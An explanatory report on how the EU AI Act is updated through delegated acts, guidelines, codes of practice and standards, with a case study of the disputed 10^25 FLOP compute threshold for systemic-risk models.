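# Codes of practice, guidance and delegated acts as ways to update AI rules without a new statute

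## How AI law is divided between statutes and the instruments made under them

Most laws on artificial intelligence come in two layers. A legislature passes a statute in general terms, and other bodies write the detail in texts they can revise without a new statute. In the European Union these texts include delegated acts, implementing acts, guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards. The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea have equivalents. "Secondary instrument" here means any text made under a statute that changes or fills in what the statute requires in practice, whether or not the text is legally binding.

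The main example is the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications can learn from the Act that its product will need human oversight, but not how often a person should check the software's choices or what training that person needs. Those answers have to come from instruments made under the Act. This arrangement is attractive because a regulator can, in principle, rewrite a guideline sooner than two legislative bodies can agree on an amendment. It also raises concerns about legitimacy, because fewer elected people, and sometimes none, vote on the text that companies follow in practice.

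### Why legislatures leave detail for later

Technology often changes faster than the statutes that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, popularized the term, but the concern is older. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known and hard to control once they are clear. In 2007, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses wrote about the law's efforts to keep up with technological change.

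AI law can fall out of date because its rules fit an earlier generation of products, or because no rule covers a new product. The AI Act has already had the second problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, and the Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind modern chatbots, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In July 2026, the Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Their stated reason was that technology and society had changed since 2024.

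A government can narrow the gap between technology and law by slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and secondary instruments are an attempt to speed up the law. Recital 173 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the Commission's delegated powers are meant to ensure that the framework can be adapted where necessary. This approach works only if secondary instruments move faster than the statute, and technical standards did not.

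### The EU institutions and the ordinary legislative procedure

Three institutions make EU statutes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and helps to enforce them. Citizens elect the European Parliament directly. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the 27 national governments and normally decides by a qualified majority, which means 55% of the states with 65% of the population. Within the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and organises the codes of practice. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) consists of representatives of the member states and advises the Commission.

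The EU normally makes or amends statutes through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, which the Parliament and the Council each examine and may amend in what is called a reading. The proposal becomes law if they agree on the same text, and fails if they still disagree after three readings. According to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws pass at first reading.

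That figure is largely due to trilogues, informal meetings at which negotiators from the three institutions settle a compromise before the formal votes. Negotiators have no time limit at first reading, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about*. Laws passed at this stage between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average, a figure from the European Parliament's research service cited in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024).

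The Digital Omnibus on AI went through the same steps. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on 20 January 2026, and two advisory committees, one for economic and social groups and one for regional governments, gave theirs in March and May. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council agreed on 29 June. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the text on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the regulation entered into force three days later.

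### The AI Act in outline

The Act regulates AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for systems. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and, since 2 December 2026, nudification. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Their providers must meet requirements on matters such as risk management and data quality, but the Omnibus has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The third level requires transparency, so that people can tell when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The remaining systems pose little or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models,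 which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other firms' products. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) sets out. Providers of systemic-risk models, those with "high-impact capabilities", must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the compute threshold). The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

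### Five instruments under the Act

Each instrument has its own legal basis. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 97 covers delegated acts, Article 96 covers guidelines, and Article 41 covers the "common specifications" that the Commission can impose by implementing act. Article 56 covers codes of practice for general-purpose models, and Article 40 covers harmonised standards. Chapter XI sets out the committee procedure for implementing acts.

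| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Who can block it | AI Act example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting experts from each member state | Yes | The Parliament or the Council, each acting alone, within three months (six if either extends the period) | The power to change the compute threshold |
| Implementing act | The Commission, under the control of a committee of member states | Yes | The committee, by a qualified majority against the draft | Common specifications for high-risk systems |
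| Guidelines | The Commission, which must involve the AI Board | No | Nobody has a veto, but a court can read the law differently | The 2026 guidelines on transparency duties |
| Code of practice | Outside participants, in a process that the AI Office organises | No; companies choose whether to sign | The Commission can find it inadequate, after an opinion from the AI Board | The general-purpose AI code of practice |
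| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following it brings a legal advantage | The Commission can decline to cite it in the Official Journal | EN 18286, on quality management |

The two kinds of binding act differ in what they can change and who controls them. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of the statute, so the Parliament and the Council can each veto it, and each can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. An implementing act leaves the statute unchanged and sets uniform conditions for applying it. National governments control these acts through a committee. If the committee rejects a draft, the Commission can try again before an appeal committee of the same governments. The Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it cannot block the act.

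The European Commission uses guidelines to explain to companies and national authorities how it interprets the law. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes. The Commission can revise guidelines on its own initiative whenever it thinks this necessary, so they are the easiest of the five to change, at least in principle. A code of practice involves more people, since the AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft it, and civil society groups, academics and other firms may support the work. Signing a code is voluntary, but if the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can set common rules through an implementing act.

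Harmonised standards are unusual because their drafters are neither legislators nor officials. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI whose members are experts from industry, academia and society at large. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft. If the finished standard passes the Commission's review, a reference to it appears in the Official Journal, and any company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the company must show that its product breaks the law. Codes of practice carry no such presumption, and the European Parliament and Council described the codes' legal effect as "limited" in the preamble to the Omnibus.

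The first AI Act standard was EN 18286, which describes how a provider should organise its internal quality controls. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in late July 2026. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published a Commission implementing decision (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). By then the original start date for the high-risk duties, 2 August 2026, had passed. The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of standards as one of the main reasons for amending the Act to postpone those duties, alongside the slow appointment of national authorities.

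The division of matters between the statute and the instruments made under it is a political choice. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start after it had decided that standards and other aids were ready. Parliament and the Council refused and wrote fixed dates into the statute, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They also kept the list of prohibited practices out of the provisions that the Commission can amend under *Article 97*, so the nudification ban needed a full legislative procedure. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold under that article.

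### Three senses of legitimacy

A rule is legitimate, roughly, if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it. Political scientists who study the EU distinguish several such reasons, and a secondary instrument can do well on one and badly on another.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy when citizens elect the people who make it or take part in making it themselves. It has output legitimacy when it solves the problem it was meant to solve. Defenders of expert regulators usually rely on output legitimacy. They argue that if a technical body sets a better threshold than a parliament would, citizens gain even though they never voted on it.

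Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy to the existing ideas of input legitimacy, which concerns people's say in decisions, and output legitimacy, which concerns the results. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the procedure is effective, transparent, accountable and open to a wide range of interests. This matters for codes and standards because their makers often hold consultations but can rarely claim an electoral mandate. Schmidt's *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) argues that throughput legitimacy is indispensable but no substitute for the other two, so consultation cannot replace either.

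Ordinary statutes are an imperfect benchmark here. They have strong democratic input because elected politicians vote on them, but closed trilogues settle most of their wording. Harmonised standards have less input, since experts reach the drafting committee through national standards bodies and no parliament votes on the text. The case for them therefore depends more on the drafting procedure, which has drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request concerns the standards bodies whose work gives companies their presumption of conformity.

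## Delegated acts: how the Commission can amend the AI Act

Delegated acts are the only one of the five instruments that let the Commission change the wording of the AI Act. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, sets the general conditions for delegated acts, and Article 97 of the AI Act applies them to AI.

Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), a statute may empower the Commission to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that statute. Amending changes words already in the statute, while supplementing adds rules alongside it. The statute must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Article 290 also provides for the veto and the right of revocation, but each statute may include or omit them.

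### From draft to rule in force

The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, although Article 290 does not mention them. The legal scholar Merijn Chamon explains the origin of this requirement in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers* (2021). When the current treaty rules took effect in 2009, the Commission announced that it would no longer have to submit such drafts to formal committees of national officials. National governments objected, and a 2016 agreement between the institutions made consultation mandatory. The experts have no vote, but the Commission must give them enough time to study the draft, explain how it will take account of their views and let them react to later changes. Chamon calls the result "comitology light", after comitology, the EU's name for the committee system that controls implementing acts.

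The Parliament and the Council can also follow this stage. Under Recital 173, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they receive all documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. Both can therefore press for changes long before they have to decide whether to veto the act.

The Commission usually also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment, although Article 97 does not require it. It does the same for implementing acts. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describes a draft implementing act under the AI Act, on investigations of general-purpose model providers, that was open for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026.

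Once the Commission has adopted the act, it notifies the Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They then have three months from notification to object, or six with an extension. This is long by EU standards. The Parliament had two months to object to a 2023 act on driver distraction warning systems in cars, according to the European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(2))* (2023). If neither objects, the act appears in the Official Journal and enters into force.

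The voting rules favour the Commission. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, at least four governments representing a little over 35% of the EU's population can block a statute, but that is not enough to block a delegated act. Neither institution can amend the text, so formally each can only accept or reject the whole act.

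The objection period ends early if the Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. In the Parliament, the responsible committee recommends this and the President announces the recommendation, which counts as approved unless a political group or enough individual members object within 24 hours. The European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(6))* (2021) records such an announcement on 26 April 2021 for a medicines regulation dated 24 March, so the Parliament's part took about five weeks. The timeline below, from a published draft to the end of scrutiny, uses that case as a guide.

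| Stage | Both institutions clear the act early | Nobody objects or asks for more time | One institution extends the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on the draft | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Scrutiny after notification | About 5 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Total | About 9 weeks | 17 weeks | 30 weeks |

The legal minimum is shorter than nine weeks, because the comment period is only a custom and the two institutions could clear an act within days. In practice, the Commission also needs time to revise and translate the draft, for which the law sets no limit. Publication takes some days more, and an act that names no starting date takes effect on the twentieth day after publication. Even so, 30 weeks is a little over half the 13 months that statutes agreed at first reading took on average.

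The AI Act has no emergency procedure for delegated acts. Some other EU laws let an urgent delegated act apply at once and require the Commission to repeal it if the Parliament or the Council later objects. *Article 10b* of one such law, preserved on the UK's legislation website, is an example. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, if a new model revealed a danger that called for a change to the Act's annexes, the Commission would have to wait out the objection period or ask for early clearance.

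The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation itself, but acts already in force stay valid. Chamon notes that, by late 2020, neither institution had revoked a delegation under any EU law. Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on their use nine months before the period ends, around the end of October 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before expiry.

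### What the Commission can change, and what it cannot

Article 97, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists each provision that contains a delegated power. The powers vary a good deal in importance.

| Provision | What the Commission can change or add |
|---|---|
| Article 6(6) and (7) | The conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk duties |
| Article 7(1) and (3) | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III |
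| Article 11(3) | The technical documentation for high-risk systems |
| Article 43(5) and (6) | The procedures for checking high-risk systems, and which systems need a check by an outside body |
| Article 47(5) | The contents of the declaration in which a provider states that its system complies |
| Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, and other benchmarks for systemic-risk models |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria in Annex XIII for designating systemic-risk models |
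| Article 53(5) and (6) | Measurement methods for general-purpose models, and the contents of their documentation |
| Article 2(13), new in 2026 | Which high-risk duties can give way to equivalent product-safety rules |
| Article 30(2), new in 2026 | The codes that define what each testing body may assess |

The Commission can use delegated acts to add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, but only within the list's eight areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement. A new use must be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission could add another kind of hiring software, for instance, but adding a use outside the eight areas would require a new statute. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

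Article 97 omits the prohibitions in Article 5, as the nudification ban showed, and also the duties of systemic-risk providers in Article 55, such as testing their models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 53, the Commission can rewrite the annexes that specify what a general-purpose provider must document, but it cannot abolish the duty to document or the duty to have a copyright policy. The Commission therefore has considerable control over which general-purpose providers carry the heaviest duties, but very little over what those duties are. If it raised the compute threshold, fewer models would automatically count as having high-impact capabilities. To strengthen the testing duty, it would have to propose an amendment to the statute.

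Most of these powers have no deadline, so the Commission decides when to use them, if at all. Parliament cannot use its veto to make the Commission act sooner. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports on an internal Commission note from February 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting down the list.

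### The powers that the Digital Omnibus added

Article 2(13) is different because it requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, by 2 August 2027. It concerns AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which already have their own safety laws, so a manufacturer might face two sets of rules on the same point, such as risk management. The delegated acts must identify these overlaps and specify which AI Act duties can give way to the product laws, for which systems and on what conditions.

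The power covers most of the high-risk requirements, from data quality to human oversight. The Commission can use it only if the product law gives equal or better protection of health, safety and fundamental rights on the point in question, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides. Much will depend on how the Commission judges equivalence, because a medical-device law, for example, may be strict about physical harm to patients but do less to prevent discrimination between them.

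The deadline also applies only to adoption, so an act could enter into force later. If the Commission adopted an act on the last permitted day and one institution extended the objection period, that period would run until early February 2028. Manufacturers would then have six months before the high-risk duties for these products begin on 2 August 2028.

The power in Article 30(2) is more administrative. It lets the Commission add, withdraw or move codes in a new Annex XIV as the technology changes. The codes sort certain high-risk systems by type, so that the approval of each notified body (an organisation that checks these systems before sale) covers the kinds of AI it is competent to assess. Separate codes cover remote biometric identification, generative AI, and emerging technologies that fit nowhere else. Both new powers last for five years from 27 July 2026 and renew in the same way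 as the older ones.

### The essential elements of a law

A statute cannot let the Commission decide the "essential elements" of a matter, however it words the delegation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this rule in *Köster* (case 25/70) in 1970, before the treaty article that now contains it existed. A German firm had forfeited a deposit on an export licence and argued that the Commission had no authority to create the deposit scheme. The Court upheld the scheme, reasoning that the legislature had to settle the basic elements of a policy by the treaty's own procedure but could leave the implementing detail to a simpler one.

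That left open who decides what is essential, a question the Court addressed in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10) in 2012. The Council had used a power to supplement the Schengen Borders Code to adopt rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, which allowed guards to stop ships and detain the people on board. The Council and the Commission argued that the legislature itself decides which parts of its law are essential. The Court annulled the rules, holding that what is essential must be decided on "objective factors amenable to judicial review" and that political choices belong to the legislature. The rules involved such choices because they interfered with people's fundamental rights and with the sovereign rights of other countries.

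Chamon finds the test close to circular, since it defines "political" and "essential" in terms of each other. Later cases make it somewhat easier to apply. In a 2015 case about Europol, the EU's police agency, the Court let the Council draw up the list of countries with which Europol could exchange personal data, because the legislature had set sufficient limits on that choice. A measure can therefore affect fundamental rights without having to be in a statute. The same reasoning probably protects the Commission's power over the high-risk list. Adding a use in policing or hiring affects people's rights, but the AI Act fixes the areas and the level of risk in advance. A power to add prohibitions with no comparable criteria would be much harder to defend.

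*Dyson* shows that a court can annul a delegated act over what looks like a technical detail. An EU directive required energy labels to show how much electricity an appliance consumes in use, and left the measurement method to the Commission. For vacuum cleaners, the Commission chose a test with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, objected that people use the machines with the container partly full. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that showing energy consumption during use was an essential element of the directive. It sent part of the case back to the General Court, the EU's lower court, which annulled the delegated regulation in November 2018 (T-544/13 RENV), more than five years after the Commission adopted it in May 2013.

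The AI Act divides the work in a similar way. Providers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources and energy that a model uses, and the Commission can set the measurement methods by delegated act. A method that left out much of the energy could face the same objection as testing a vacuum cleaner while it is empty.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid brought a similar case against the Commission. After the diesel emissions scandal, it had introduced a new road test with a multiplier that in effect let cars exceed the statutory limits. The General Court ruled in 2018 that the limits were essential and that the Commission could not loosen them indirectly. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so the 2018 ruling is weak support for a challenge to a change in the compute threshold. Such a challenge would also differ in substance,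 because the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to change the threshold.

Chamon argues that the Commission's mistake in both cases was to work against the objectives for which it had received the power, whether or not the element was essential. The distinction matters because a judge must raise a breach of the essential-elements rule even if the parties do not, but has no such duty for a breach of the objectives. The courts have therefore made their own scrutiny stricter by calling ordinary measurement errors breaches of essential elements.

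### How often the Parliament and the Council object

The European Parliament rarely objects to delegated acts. According to its activity report for 2019 to 2024, it received 166 in its 2009–2014 term, 646 in the next and 901 in the one after that, and objected to 16 in total, just under 1%. Ten of those objections came by 2019, according to its mid-term report, so six came in the last and busiest term, and the rate fell as the volume rose. In that last term, the full chamber also voted down 15 proposed objections. The Parliament cleared only 36 of the 901 acts early. It complained that the Commission often adopted acts late and then asked for early clearance, which requires three layers of decision under severe time pressure.

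The Council objects even less often. In *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (2017), the political scientist Michael Kaeding examined all 545 delegated acts submitted between December 2009 and April 2017. The Council blocked two, one on the Galileo satellite system and one on the format of research spending data. The Parliament considered objections to 33 and passed six, on subjects that included baby food, cadmium in lighting and packaged investment products. Sixteen of the other objections failed in committee, before the full Parliament voted on them.

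### Whether a rarely used veto is real control

The low number of vetoes could mean that the veto has little effect, or that the threat of one works. Kaeding argues that the Commission wants to avoid a public defeat, so it anticipates objections or makes concessions while the text is still a draft. Parliament and the Council would then exercise "latent control" over the Commission. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, point to the United States, where Congress had a similar veto for nearly 50 years and seldom used it before the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in 1983.

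Some direct evidence supports this view. About once a month, the Parliament's economic committee has publicly discussed one or two delegated acts chosen by the political groups, and its members have used the possibility of a veto as leverage. Kaeding also describes two cases, on animal testing and on seat belts for children in aircraft, in which committees drafted objections but withdrew them after the Commission indicated that it would make the changes in a later revision. However, both cases arose under an older scrutiny procedure, and the committees obtained only a promise about the next version of the rules.

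A low veto rate fits both accounts. Kaeding gives two reasons for it. One is that the Commission gives way early, which would mean the control is working. But he also stresses that an objection is hard to organise, because the subject is technical, the deadline is short, and supporters must win over a committee and then an absolute majority of the chamber. That difficulty gives the Commission less reason to fear a veto. Between 2019 and 2024, 15 objections were defeated on the floor of the Parliament and six succeeded, which suggests that this second reason matters a great deal.

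The history of one definition also counts against the idea that the Commission reliably anticipates opposition. One of the six vetoes in Kaeding's data concerned the meaning of "engineered nanomaterials" in food. In April 2024 the Parliament vetoed a new delegated act on the same definition, under a different food law, by 388 votes to 188 with 47 abstentions (Parltrack, *Definition of 'engineered nanomaterials'*, 2024). The Commission had good reason to expect resistance and still lost heavily. The vote does show that the threat of a veto is real when enough members care about the subject. By contrast, none of the 33 challenges that Kaeding lists concerned the vacuum-cleaner labels, and that rule was annulled only after Dyson, a competitor that could afford lawyers, challenged it in court.

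The veto is therefore likely to restrain the Commission most on AI questions that already divide politicians, such as which models face the heaviest duties. It will probably restrain the Commission less on measurement methods and documentation annexes, because few members of parliament will see the stakes in time. Even when the threat of a veto works, it works through private negotiation. Kaeding describes members of parliament who learn of problems from interest groups and take those groups' demands to the Commission. He and Stack leave open whether this makes the Commission more accountable or only makes lobbying cheaper. In Schmidt's terms, the veto may add to input legitimacy because elected politicians gain influence over the text, but it weakens throughput legitimacy because the public cannot see what those politicians asked for or on whose behalf.

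## The compute threshold for systemic-risk models: a delegated power in practice

The power to change the compute threshold has been in dispute since 2025, and the Commission has not yet used it. The threshold has stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) since the Parliament and the Council settled the Act's terms in December 2023. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, used about 50 times that amount.

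### How a model comes under the heavier duties

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the Commission need not prove them.

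Besides the compute threshold, Article 51 mentions benchmarks and other technical tools, but the Commission has yet to specify any by delegated act. Until it does, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission only if its model meets the threshold or a related test for modified models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a small regulator a definite cutoff.

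A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that its model will cross it. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, and it may be notified before the model exists. Once a model crosses the threshold, its provider must carry out the systemic-risk duties, and an open-source provider loses its exemptions from documentation duties. Since August 2026, a breach can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

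A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission does not count safeguards as evidence that a model presents no systemic risk, because it regards them as a way of managing that risk. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties cease to apply from that point, but the provider must notify again if the facts change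 substantially.

The power to change the threshold is worded unusually. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, whereas Article 52 only "empowers" the Commission to update the criteria for designating individual models. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls the Article 51 power a statutory duty, while the Commission's guidelines say the Commission "is empowered" to use it. The phrase "when necessary" makes these readings less different in practice, because the Commission is the first to judge whether a change is necessary. Still, "shall" makes inaction harder to defend once the Commission accepts that the threshold is out of date.

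### Estimating training compute

The guidelines let providers use any method they believe to be accurate within 30%. They give a simple formula for large language models of the "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The factor is six because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

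Take a model with 72 billion parameters, the size of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, and 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24

This is below the threshold, and close to the 7.9 × 10^24 that Epoch AI gives for Qwen-2.5 72B. Now take 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 15 trillion tokens, which Caputo gives as typical of leading models:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

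This is well above the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate for the Llama model is 3.8 × 10^25. The margin of error matters more for the smaller model, which would be just over the threshold if the true figure were 30% higher than 7.9 × 10^24.

The other method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission's example assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks.

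A recital to the Act counts computation used to improve a model before deployment toward the threshold, so fine-tuning counts as well as pretraining, the long initial run on a large body of text. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company could therefore use far more than 10^25 operations to train a parent model and distil it into a product that stays under the threshold.

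These inclusions and exclusions shift the effective threshold, yet they appear in non-binding guidelines that neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto. The Commission has said the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If the Commission began to count the compute used to train the parent model, some distilled models would exceed the threshold without any change to the number in Article 51.

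### Why a fixed number ages in both directions

The threshold covers more models each year because companies keep building larger ones. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) appeared, a "handful of companies" were developing systemic-risk models, and a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI's latest published count, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that might be. Going by the names on the list, 12 developers made the 33 models.

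That count is an estimate, because many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data. Where details are missing, Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its tests. For some models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and decides whether to count them based on the developer's resources and the model's performance. The upward trend is much less uncertain than the total. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

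Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a model can match last year's leaders and stay below the 10^25 threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to this in January 2025 with a model that it said had cost a fraction of its rivals' budgets. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) notes that techniques applied after pretraining can also greatly improve particular skills with a modest amount of computation. DeepSeek spent only about 20% of the training budget for its R1 reasoning model on this stage, though that was a large share for the time.

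Reasoning models create a further gap. They improve their answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question, and this computation does not count towards the threshold because it is not training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the threshold. Caputo argues that the threshold may miss the real source of such models' abilities unless regulators stretch the phrase "computation used for its training" quite far. He based his wider case on early signs that pretraining was running out of good data, which other researchers disputed, but the gap exists whether or not he was right about that.

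The threshold therefore covers older models that are no longer near the frontier and misses newer ones that have reached high capabilities with less compute. Raising or lowering the threshold would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

### The dispute over an update

In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged to Pinsent Masons that many models had probably exceeded the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time, but not when, or whether it should be raised or lowered.

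That July, the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

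Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief national governments on its plan to update the threshold at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider plan to simplify digital law.

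In October 2025 the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six external studies to inform its work on general-purpose models. In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. The Centre stressed that the studies did not represent the Commission's position.

The LexisNexis summary of the Commission's February list of plans for 2026 made the threshold review a priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the same list had moved down "the criteria for designating a model 'with systemic risk'". Both accounts can be right, because the threshold and the criteria for designating individual models fall under separate powers, and LexisNexis treats them as separate items. Reviewing the threshold does not commit the Commission to changing it.

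By April, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months, and the rules would become enforceable in August. Bertuzzi saw the threshold as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and how such flexibility would fit with companies' need for predictable law.

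The Commission did not change the number by the August date. Its website still listed 10^25 in late November 2026, and in early December there was no public sign of a delegated act on the threshold, adopted or in draft.

The procedure cannot explain the delay. If the Commission had published a draft on the day of the planned briefing in September 2025, even the slowest timetable, at 30 weeks, would have ended in mid-April 2026. The delegated power was meant to be quicker than a statute, but it produced nothing over roughly the same months in which the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the full legislative procedure. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 51 unchanged.

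One likely reason the threshold has not changed is that the evidence pointed in both directions, so any new number would have been open to attack. But keeping the same number as training runs grow brings more companies under the heaviest duties each year, although no elected politician has voted for the expansion and no official has had to justify it.

### Whether to raise, lower or replace the number

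Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of ability, the number should fall over time, because better algorithms allow models to reach that level with less compute. If the aim is to track the most advanced models, the number should rise as the largest models grow. The Act's text fits the second aim better. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", which under the guidelines does not refer to a fixed level. Oddly, a model can therefore in principle stop being a systemic risk when a competitor releases a better one, even though its own abilities have not changed.

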